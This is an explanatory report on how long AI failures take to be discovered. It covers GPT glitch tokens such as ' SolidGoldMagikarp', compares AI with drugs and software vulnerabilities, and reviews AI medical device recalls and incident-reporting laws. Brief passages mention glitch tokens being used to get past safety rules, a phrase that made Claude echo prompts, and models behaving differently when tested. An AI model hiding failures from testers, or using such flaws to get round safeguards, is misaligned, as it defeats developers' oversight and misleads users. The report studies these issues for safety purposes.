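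Searching would still leave the background rate unknown, but a company can avoid needing it by comparing versions of its own product. OpenAI already gives new versions to some users and not others. If it assigned versions at random and one raised the weekly share of users with signs of psychosis from 0.07% to 0.077%, the difference would reach three standard deviations with about 2.7 million people in each group, well under 1% of ChatGPT's users. The test would not show how either version compares with having no chatbot, and a version that invites people to confide might reveal more symptoms without causing any. Even so, it would be better evidence of cause than anything published so far.

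Hospitals could supply the other half of the data, because they know who became ill. Bergson and colleagues recommend asking about AI use routinely, and *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* offers clinicians a set of topics to cover. If doctors asked every patient, researchers could compare chatbot use between people with a first psychotic episode and similar people without one. To find out whether the heavy use or the symptoms came first, they would also need dated transcripts, with the patients' consent. Lawsuits may bring out some transcripts, as they did Merck's unpublished data on rofecoxib. OpenAI says that a number of mental health cases against it now form a single proceeding in California.

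## Tokens that made GPT models malfunction: unnoticed for years, then quick to find

If a chatbot cannot repeat a word that a user has just typed, the fault is plainly the chatbot's. Several GPT models had this fault with more than a hundred unusual strings. The strings had been in a public list since 2019, but nobody reported the fault until early 2023. In the simple model of discovery through use, the failure was easy to recognise but rarely encountered, because practically nobody typed the strings.

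### How a username became a token

Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number. Developers usually build the vocabulary by running a procedure called byte-pair encoding on a sample of text. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often into a new piece, until the vocabulary is large enough. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 tokens, and GPT-3 uses the same ones.

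A string that is common enough in the sample gets its own token, even if it is common in only one place. One such place was r/counting, a Reddit forum where people take turns posting ever larger numbers. Its most active member, davidjl123, had posted there 163,477 times, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The follow-up post *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces the token " davidjl" (the space at the start is part of the token) and several others to the forum's ranking of its members. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is another Reddit username.

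The model learns what the tokens mean later, often from different text. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that starts out random and that training adjusts mainly when the token appears. If the developers leave the counting forum out of the training text, the embedding of " SolidGoldMagikarp" never acquires a meaning. When a user types the name, the model receives token number 43,453 instead of the letters, so it can't infer the name from its spelling.

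### A search for something else

Rumbelow and Watkins came across these tokens while developing a way to find the prompt most likely to make a model produce a chosen word (*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, 2023). Their method relied on related tokens having similar embeddings, so they sorted the embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each one. They expected that token to be typical of its cluster, but they kept getting the same few strings, such as " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of these turned out to lie close to the average of all the embeddings.

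A web search explained little, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT about " SolidGoldMagikarp", and it treated it as the word "distribute". They then asked an older GPT-3 model to repeat the strings. It replied that it couldn't hear them, spelled out unrelated words or, in one case, answered "You're a jerk." Next, they tested all 50,257 tokens on this model and gave the few thousand suspicious ones to ChatGPT, which left 374. Of these, 241 were mostly fragments of familiar words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". Their final list of seriously faulty tokens has 141 entries.

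That is one token in about 360. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could have found a faulty one by asking the model to repeat a few hundred random tokens, but apparently nobody had thought to try. Like the OpenBSD flaw, the faulty tokens were found only through a search, but the people who found the tokens were looking for something else.

Rumbelow and Watkins published their post on LessWrong on 5 February 2023, according to the forum's page *Glitch Tokens*. Others had already mentioned the fault in public in a Twitter thread of 2 February, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023). One person there suggests trying to make GPT-3 repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", and another reports that ChatGPT reliably answers "distribute".

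The choice of starting point affects the latency far more than a difference of three days. The latency was between three and just over four years if counted from GPT-2's release in 2019, but 64 days if counted from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Later tests confirmed that GPT-2 had dozens of faulty tokens, but " SolidGoldMagikarp" was not among them and became faulty only in later models.

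OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT by 14 February, nine days after the post, but GPT-3 models still gave strange answers. In June, Willison reported a similar failure in a later model, GPT-4, which wrote "jndl" or "JDL" when told to repeat " davidjl".

### From accident to routine check

Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that the faulty tokens had hardly appeared in training, which they thought might partly explain the malfunctions. Automatic methods for finding such tokens followed about 14 months later. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) looked for unusual clusters of embeddings. A few weeks later, *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) used a simpler clue that also helped confirm the cause.

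Many developers train models with weight decay, which shrinks every number in the model slightly at each step. Training keeps restoring the numbers that the model uses. If a token never appears in the training data, nothing restores its embedding, which shrinks towards zero. Land and Bartolo therefore measure the length of each embedding (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) and treat the tokens with the shortest embeddings as suspect. This doesn't work for models that use the same embeddings for reading and for writing, so for those they check whether a token's embedding points in nearly the same direction as the embeddings of tokens known to be unused.

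They then test the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary with prompts that would make a model repeat any normal token. They count a token as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1% in every version of the prompt.

Land and Bartolo checked both the method and the explanation on OLMo, a model with public training data. The measurements closely tracked how often each token had appeared in training. When they tested almost the whole vocabulary, 191 tokens failed, and more than nine in ten of these were among the 2% of tokens that the shortcut had picked out.

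They found faulty tokens in all 24 models for which they give results. Six of them show what makes the problem worse:

| Model | Source of the vocabulary | Tokens | Confirmed faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Its own training text | 50,277 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 | GPT-NeoX | 50,280 | 178 |
| GPT-2 XL | Made for GPT-2 | 50,257 | 67 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 50,295 | 103 |
| Llama 3 8B | OpenAI's GPT-4 vocabulary, extended | 128,256 | 556 |
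| Qwen1.5 32B | OpenAI's GPT-4 vocabulary, extended | 151,646 | 2,450 |

GPT-NeoX and OLMo have nearly the same vocabulary, but OLMo was trained on different text and has almost 18 times as many faulty tokens. Land and Bartolo traced several long faulty tokens in StarCoder2, a programming model, to a single document that repeated a very long variable name. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* describes another source. Byte-pair encoding builds long tokens by merging shorter ones, and it keeps the intermediate pieces, such as " TheNitrome" in " TheNitromeFan", even if they almost never occur alone.

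The test has since become routine. The language-model testing tool garak includes prompts that ask a model to repeat the tokens on the 2023 list. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, 2026) describes a search for tokens that leave a model most uncertain what to write next, and reports results for ten models.

### Odd tokens in newer models

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 with a new vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. The next day Tianle Cai, a PhD student at Princeton, listed the 100 longest Chinese tokens, according to MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o’s Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024). Only three were common in everyday conversation. The rest were phrases from gambling and pornography, probably because OpenAI had not removed spam from the text it used to build the vocabulary. When another student, Zhengyang Geng, asked GPT-4o to translate some of the long tokens,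 it translated words that were not in his prompt.

Cai didn't need Land and Bartolo's method, since anyone who reads Chinese could see that the list was full of spam. But by then people knew that a strange token could make a model malfunction, so Geng knew what to try next.

The latencies for later models are also short:

| Model | Release | First known report | Latency | Was this kind of flaw known? |
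|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | February 2023 | 3 to 4 years | No |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 14 May 2024 | 1 day | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | By 26 January 2025 | At most 31 days | Yes |
| gpt-oss | 5 August 2025 | By 19 September 2025 | At most 45 days | Yes |

The report on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came from a test that told it to repeat one string and nothing else. Willison (2025) notes that the model sometimes treated the token " Nameeee" as an emoji and sometimes as a mathematical expression. Anyone can download the weights of the two gpt-oss models, and their release date comes from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

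If we take GPT-2's latency as four years, the four latencies average a little over a year, which describes none of them well. It would be reasonable to forecast that this kind of flaw will be found within days or weeks in the next open model. GPT-2's latency is a better guide for kinds of flaw that nobody has yet imagined, so anyone publishing a latency should state whether the kind of flaw was already known.

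However, knowing what kind of flaw to look for can't explain the whole difference. Far more people were examining language models in 2024 than in 2019, and some of them would probably have come across faulty tokens even without the 2023 post. The first discovery also depended on luck, and a single case can't show how long a lucky discovery usually takes.

Although the faulty tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary were found quickly, OpenAI kept using that vocabulary in o1, o3, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, according to *Speculating LLMs’ Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025). The two gpt-oss models use an extended version of it, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss*. A developer can't easily replace a model's vocabulary, because the model has learned everything in terms of those tokens.

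*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) splits a faulty token into smaller ones before the model reads it. In one example, a model mistook "fortawesome" for a game about building forts. With a space inserted after "fort", the model correctly described it as a library of icons. The method repaired 85% of faulty tokens on average across ten open models, including several from 2026.

Tang and colleagues counted between 12% and 20% of each vocabulary as faulty before the repair, whereas Land and Bartolo had typically found 0.1% to 1%. The difference doesn't mean the problem has grown, because Tang and colleagues also asked each model to spell every token and count its characters, and they counted a token as faulty if the model failed any of the three tasks.

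### What the check can't reach

Land and Bartolo's shortcut needs a model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish for their leading models. Testing whether a model can repeat its tokens requires only access to the model and a list of strings to try. OpenAI publishes its vocabularies, and Land and Bartolo already had a list of suspect tokens from open models that reuse GPT-4's vocabulary. They found that every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of these tokens. In September 2025, an outside analysis used the weights of gpt-oss to find strings that the closed GPT-5 could not repeat. Some of those strings had unusually long embeddings, so a search for short embeddings would have missed them.

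Faulty tokens are much harder for outsiders to find when a company keeps its vocabulary private. Land and Bartolo used a published tokenizer for Claude 2 to guess which tokens might be faulty, and some of the guesses worked on Claude 2.1. None worked on Claude 3, which seems to have a different vocabulary. Claude 3 may have had faulty tokens too, but outsiders would have had to guess which strings to try. Anthropic could have run the whole test itself, since it has the vocabulary and the weights.

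Faulty tokens are also unusually easy to test for, even inside a company. The vocabulary is finite, so a tester can go through all of it, and a program can check whether the model repeated each token correctly. Few other chatbot failures have either advantage. GPT-4o's 200,000 tokens can form about 3 × 10²⁶ sequences of five tokens, far too many to test one by one. No program can check as simply whether an answer flatters the user or encourages a delusion.

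Claude Opus 5 had a fault of this harder sort. Anthropic released the model on 24 July 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*). Someone posting as Hruss then described, in *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a short phrase of ordinary words that made Claude write what looked like the rest of the user's prompt instead of answering it. Checking a list of tokens would not have found this phrase. Tang and colleagues cite the post in October, so the fault was found at most about three months after the release of Opus 5. But the phrase also seemed to work on Opus 4.8, so the fault may be older. Some commenters could not reproduce it, and one thought that Anthropic had already patched it on its website.

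The faulty GPT tokens did little known harm, which may be one reason nobody looked for them sooner. But Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, found that such tokens can help people get past the safety rules of commercial systems. They reported this to nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

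## Which comparison predicts which AI failure

GPT-2's faulty tokens went unreported for three to four years. That is close to the median of 4.2 years before US regulators acted on drugs with late harms, and the mean of 4.1 years before developers fixed open-source vulnerabilities. But most of the chatbot failures that made the news surfaced within days, so a forecast of four years would have been far too long for most of them.

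The reasons why some discoveries in another field are fast and others slow may apply to AI even if the field's average speed doesn't. A drug's harm tends to be found quickly if many people take the drug and soon develop an illness that they would seldom have had anyway. A software flaw tends to be found quickly if ordinary use often triggers it or if skilled people are looking for it. The table applies the reasons from both fields to eight AI failures, with "fast" meaning within weeks and "slow" meaning more than a year.

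| Failure | Latency | Four years is too long by a factor of | Drug mechanism predicts | Software mechanism predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Under 16 hours | Over 2,000 | Fast | Fast |
| ChatGPT's flattery | At most about 3 days | About 500 or more | Fast | Fast |
| Joke advice in AI Overviews | About 9 days | About 160 | Fast | Fast |
| Gemini's images of people | At most about 20 days | 70 or more | Fast | Fast |
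| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | Days, then about a month to confirmation | About 50, counted to confirmation | Fast complaints, slower confirmation | Fast |
| Delusions among ChatGPT users | About 2.5 years from ChatGPT's release | 1.6 | Slow | Fast |
| GPT-2's faulty tokens | 3 to 4 years | 1 to 1.3 | Fast | Slow |
| GPT-4o's faulty tokens | 1 day | About 1,500 | Fast | Fast, once testers knew what to try |

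The averages are close to the actual latency only for the delusions and for GPT-2's tokens. The match for the delusions is partly due to ChatGPT's age, since no failure in it can yet have a latency of much more than four years. The averages don't describe their own fields very well either. For example, the first report of a withdrawn medicine's harm might come within a year of launch or after more than ten.

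Part of the trouble is that years are a poor unit for comparing drugs with chatbots. If a drug has a million new patients a year and its harm surfaces after four years, the harm took four million exposures to surface. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day reaches four million in about an hour. Counting exposures instead of years would have given a better prediction for Grok, but it would have wrongly predicted that somebody would notice the delusions within about an hour.

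Both mechanisms do well on failures that anyone could see in a single answer, so only three rows help show which comparison is better. The software mechanism fails on the delusions because it assumes that users recognize failures. Edward Adams's model of faults at IBM, for instance, works if users report every failure, and people do usually notice when a program crashes. The same assumption leads the mechanism to predict too early a discovery for the Claude requests sent to the wrong servers, because the effects looked like ordinary mediocre answers.

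The drug comparison doesn't predict how quickly the malfunction with GPT-2's tokens was found. Everyone who takes a drug is exposed to it, but almost no one who used a GPT model typed " SolidGoldMagikarp". Someone who counted all users as exposed would have expected such an obvious malfunction to be found at once.

This is a lenient test of the mechanisms, because predicting "fast" or "slow" is easier than predicting a number of years, and anyone who scores these cases now already knows how they turned out. Three cases are also very few. Still, the mechanisms fail where one would expect them to, which is some reason to trust them elsewhere.

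### Matching the comparison to the failure

Drug surveillance is the better guide when the harm happens to a person and resembles something that happens to people anyway. A chatbot might make some users lonelier or less willing to see a doctor. Nobody can tell from complaints alone how much of this the chatbot causes. As with rofecoxib, somebody has to compare the number of cases among users with the number expected without the chatbot.

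Vulnerability research is the better comparison when ordinary use rarely triggers the flaw. An odd phrase that switches off a model's safety rules may go unnoticed through billions of conversations. How soon it is found depends on how many people or AI systems are looking for such flaws and how good they are at finding them.

If a failure is visible in one answer and fairly common, a developer needs neither comparison to estimate how long it will take to find. It can apply the simple model of discovery through use to its own traffic, and the estimate will usually be a few days.

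AI failures are hardest to find when they are both rare and difficult to recognise. For example, a chatbot might give slightly wrong doses for one uncommon medicine, and the harm to patients would look like their illness getting worse. Few users would encounter the error, fewer would suspect it, and a tester would need to know the medicine well to notice it. The closest precedent is probably glatiramer, which received its boxed warning 28 years after approval.

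### A forecast that combines use and search

When users and searchers can both find a failure, their discovery rates add. Let u be the rate per year at which users find it, and s the rate per year at which searchers do. If the two are independent, the chance that the failure is still hidden after t years is e^(−ut) × e^(−st) = e^(−(u + s)t), so the mean wait is 1 / (u + s) years.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and a certain failure occurs in one in 10 million of them, or ten times a day. If one in 10,000 of these failures leads to a report, there are 0.001 reports a day, so u is 0.365 a year. For s, this example uses the rate for open-source software, where a mean vulnerability lifetime of four years implies 0.25 a year. The two rates add up to 0.615 a year, so the mean wait for discovery is 1.6 years, and the chance of discovery within one year is 1 − e^(−0.615),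 or 46%. Users would discover the failure first about 59% of the time, and it would occur in about 5,900 conversations, on average, before anyone discovered it.

The forecast changes a lot if the inputs do:

| Change to the example | u | s | Mean wait | Chance of discovery within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.365 | 0.25 | 1.6 years | 46% |
| No search at all | 0.365 | 0 | 2.7 years | 31% |
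| One failure in 1,000 reported | 3.65 | 0.25 | 94 days | 98% |
| One failure in 100,000 reported | 0.0365 | 0.25 | 3.5 years | 25% |
| Search ten times as productive | 0.365 | 2.5 | 127 days | 94% |

Of these inputs, only the number of conversations is close to a known figure. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so 100 million conversations a day is plausible for a leading chatbot and may be low. The failure rate is invented for the example. The share of failures reported is a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, which moves the mean wait from about three months to three and a half years. By one estimate, people report about 6% of suspected drug reactions, 600 times the share assumed here. But patients can ask a doctor whether a drug is to blame, while most chatbot users who get a strange answer presumably just ask again.

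Nobody has measured the search rate for AI, so that rate is also a guess. The software figure may be too high because it leaves out flaws nobody has found, or too low because it predates most use of AI to search for flaws.

A developer can estimate the failure rate for behaviour that a tester can name in advance. Jones and colleagues forecast rare behaviours at up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. At that ratio, a developer who tested 10,000 queries could foresee a behaviour likely to appear in 10 million. No comparable method exists for estimating the chance that a user will recognise the failure and report it.

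Search becomes far more important if the company acts only on the fifth complaint. The average wait would then be nearly 14 years with users alone and about 3.7 years with users and search.

Uncertainty about the reporting share also affects what a period without reports implies. Suppose the share is equally likely to be one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. The chance of discovery within a year is then 61%. But if the failure exists and a year passes without a report, there is about a 97% chance that the lower share is the true one, and the expected further wait is 3.4 years. A first year without reports makes it less likely that a serious failure exists, but any failure that does exist will probably take longer to find than first expected.

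The two rates are also connected, which their sum doesn't show. If a failure appears only in a language with few speakers, fewer users will run into it and fewer testers will think to look for it. Failures with a low u will therefore often have a low s too, so search will make up for missing user reports less often than the formula suggests.

### Where AI differs from medicines and software

Some features of AI should make its failures faster to find than drug side effects or software vulnerabilities. A chatbot update can reach hundreds of millions of people in two days, far faster than any drug. This shortens the wait for the first report, but more failures then happen between that report and the fix.

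Chatbot companies also keep transcripts, whereas a drug company has no record of what happened to most of its patients. OpenAI could count how often ChatGPT mentioned goblins, for example. Transcripts mainly shorten the time it takes to confirm a failure, but only if somebody searches them, and they don't record what happened to the user after the conversation. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the automatic filters that companies already run on what users type and what models answer. It calls such detection necessary but not sufficient, and adds that no single organisation can see every sign of harm. A filter for forbidden content would have had nothing to flag in an ordinary-looking conversation about physics that was feeding somebody's delusion.

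AI systems that search for flaws in other AI systems should raise s, perhaps by a lot. In the worked example, a tenfold rise cuts the mean wait from 1.6 years to about four months. The gain will probably be largest for failures that a program can check, such as a crash or a model's inability to repeat a token, because the searching system can confirm them at once. Whether an answer is too flattering is a matter of judgement, and the AI system judging it may have the same fault.

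Other differences slow discovery. Most leading models have closed weights, so outsiders can't use methods that examine a model's insides, such as the shortcut for finding faulty tokens. The effect may be modest, because secret flaws in the RAND study lasted almost as long in open-source programs as in closed ones, and the company can search its own weights. Outsiders also can't tell when a closed model has changed, which makes it harder to connect a complaint with its cause.

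A model may also behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. Drugs do not do this, and software does so only occasionally and by accident, as Claude's dropped-word fault did under debugging tools. If a model hid a failure in nine tests out of ten, s would fall from 0.25 to 0.025 and the mean wait in the example would rise to 2.6 years. The effect could be much worse for a failure that users seldom trigger, because search is then nearly the only way to find it. The tests would also falsely reassure developers. Watching real conversations avoids the problem, unless the model can also tell when it is being watched.

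Replacing models quickly makes recorded latencies shorter and leaves more failures undiscovered. In the example, if a maker replaces its model after six months, there is a 26% chance that someone has found the failure by then. If the successor inherits the failure, as later OpenAI models inherited GPT-4o's vocabulary, users and searchers get more time to find it, but an outsider who counts from the newest release will record too short a latency. If the successor does not inherit it, the failure disappears before anyone finds it, so it never enters the statistics and nobody learns what caused it.

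Nearly all of these differences should speed up the discovery of failures that users can see. Their net effect on quiet failures is much less certain, mainly because nobody knows how often models will behave differently when tested, or how much of its stored text each company will search for harms to users.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

AI medical devices, most of which analyse medical images, allow a more direct check because US regulators record when each device enters the market and when it is recalled. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared devices against the agency's recall database as of November 2024. It found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices (6.3%). Of these recalls, 79 (43.4%) began within a year of clearance, about double the share for all devices that reached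 the market by the same route. That route does not require makers to test devices prospectively on patients.

Since the average recalled device had three recalls, a few devices with many recalls could account for much of that 43%. A better measure counts only each device's first recall and allows for devices that have not been on sale for long. Using this method, Lee and colleagues estimated that 3.4% of devices are recalled within one year, 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five. About two fifths of the devices recalled within five years are therefore first recalled in year one, so recalls are still concentrated early by this measure.

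The yearly rate of first recalls falls from about 3.4% in the first year to 1.6% in the next two years and 0.9% in the two after that. Bugs in the Linux kernel follow a similar pattern.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 458 days from approval to recall, with the middle half between 263 and 1,092 days. It covers mostly the same devices as the earlier evidence, so it isn't an independent second confirmation. Its list of 43 recalled devices out of 903 also comes from an earlier paper, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker and colleagues, 2025), which puts the time from approval to recall at 1.2 years.

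Device recalls are best compared with the 4.2 years that regulators took to act on drugs, since a recall is also an action. The median for devices is less than a third of that. The gap is partly because many of the devices are new, and a device cleared in 2023 can't have had a late recall by 2024. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also left out software updates that makers did not label as recalls, so their data may miss some of the fastest fixes.

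Not all of these were failures of AI. Makers recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software-only products, and Ren and colleagues' data include reports of electrical and mechanical problems. But Lee and colleagues classify 109 of the 182 recalls as diagnostic or measurement errors, which are closer to what people fear from medical AI.

It is less clear how the makers learned of the problems. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database of device problems and the safety notices of 18 European countries, and found nothing in either for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They matched records by the names of makers and devices, so they may have missed some records. Even so, makers probably found many of the faults themselves or heard about them privately.

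Public companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may press such companies to launch too early. But public companies probably also sell more units, and a more widely used device has more chances to fail and be reported. The study doesn't adjust for how much each device was used. This is less of a concern for another finding, that devices without reported clinical testing had 2.8 times the odds of recall, since it isn't obvious why those devices would have more users.

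Recalls also reveal little about quiet failures. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, argues that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed, and that worse performance for one group of patients is not a problem hospitals normally report. Fewer than one in three of the 903 devices had published results by sex, and fewer than one in four had them by age, so a hospital often has no figure to compare its own results with. A device can also perform worse even though it hasn't changed. When the coronavirus pandemic began in 2020, tools that predict sepsis suddenly performed much worse because hospitals had different patients. In such a case, latency should be measured from the change in patients, which no recall database records.

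Some of the 92% of devices that last five years without a recall may therefore have been failing for years. The recall data support the expectation that visible malfunctions are found early, but they can't be used to test what drug surveillance suggests about harms that look like ordinary illness.

### What a reporting system could change

Gailmard and colleagues propose requiring AI developers to report a narrow set of severe events, while users and businesses report lesser harms voluntarily. Starting with a narrow set would keep trivial reports from overwhelming regulators. Companies that reported promptly would get some protection from punishment, unless they had been wilfully negligent. Reports would go through existing channels where possible, so those about medical devices would go to the FDA.

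They draw on 11 American systems. NASA's aviation reporting system lets pilots report their own mistakes with some immunity, and the road safety regulator has required makers of automated driving systems to report crashes within a day. A partnership between universities and regulators found some drug reactions sooner than the FDA did alone.

In the worked example, a system that collected one in 1,000 failures instead of one in 10,000 would cut the mean wait from 1.6 years to about three months. That gain depends on ordinary users knowing that the system exists and taking the trouble to use it. Requiring developers to report failures wouldn't have the same effect, because they can report only the failures they know about. Gailmard and colleagues concede that people can report an event only if they recognise it. Someone who believes a chatbot's account of their secret mission is therefore unlikely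 to report it.

Borrowing coordinated vulnerability disclosure from software would help the other route. In this practice, the finder of a flaw tells the maker privately, and they publish it once there is a fix. Gailmard and colleagues suggest that AI safety could copy it, with anonymised databases and public dashboards. Outside researchers would know where to send their findings and have less reason to fear a lawsuit, so more of them might search. The first public report would come later than it otherwise might, because the flaw stays private during the repair. Reports also pile up if nobody has time to deal with them, as Project Glasswing showed, though an AI company that owns its model is better placed to respond than a volunteer.

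An increase in reports would not necessarily show that AI was becoming more dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count combines how much people use AI, how often it does harm, and how readily people report the harm. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024, which they counted as two cases, and 12 for 2025, which they counted as between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Only six of the 12 concerned individual people, and one of the others drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Most of the increase must have come from a few entries that each summarised many cases.

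Measuring how often AI systems fail requires figures on use as well as on harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that mandatory reports on autonomous vehicles yield reliable incident rates because analysts can divide the number of incidents by the distance travelled. For chatbots, analysts could divide by the number of conversations, broken down by type of user and model version. Companies have these numbers but seldom publish them.

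### Reporting duties in December 2026

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. According to the text on CounselStack, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents through a portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but the office has to review only developers' reports.

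Like the 72-hour rule for cyber incidents, both deadlines start only when the organisation knows of the incident, so they can't speed up discovery. The definition of an incident is also narrow. According to the National Law Review's summary, it covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its own developer to get round safety controls. None of the eight failures in the table of latencies clearly qualifies, not even the delusions. The definition of catastrophic risk in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) also excludes dangerous information from a model if people can easily find much the same elsewhere.

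The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. Outsiders can search the FDA's individual reports for an unexpected link between a drug and an illness, but they could hardly do a similar search with a yearly summary.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Mengesha and colleagues judge that both states' laws cover only a few developers, and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control.

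The EU's AI Act covers more companies. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and providers and users of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, to report them to national authorities. But according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so only the duty on general-purpose models applies for now. Mengesha and colleagues add that nobody has to combine the reports from different authorities or publish them, and that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

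As they stand, these laws would probably have sped up few of the discoveries in the table. Users found the visible failures within days without any law, and the failures that took longer to find either fall outside the laws' definitions or were unknown to the companies. The laws may be more useful for confirming failures, or for warning one company about a flaw that another has already found, if regulators pass the information on. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend California's approach as a way to gather evidence for later policy, but they say the state will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

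California may go further. In November 2026 the state published recommendations, which are not law, to expand incident reporting and to require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The testing requirement would do more to help find failures than expanded reporting, because more people would be looking for failures that no user has reported.
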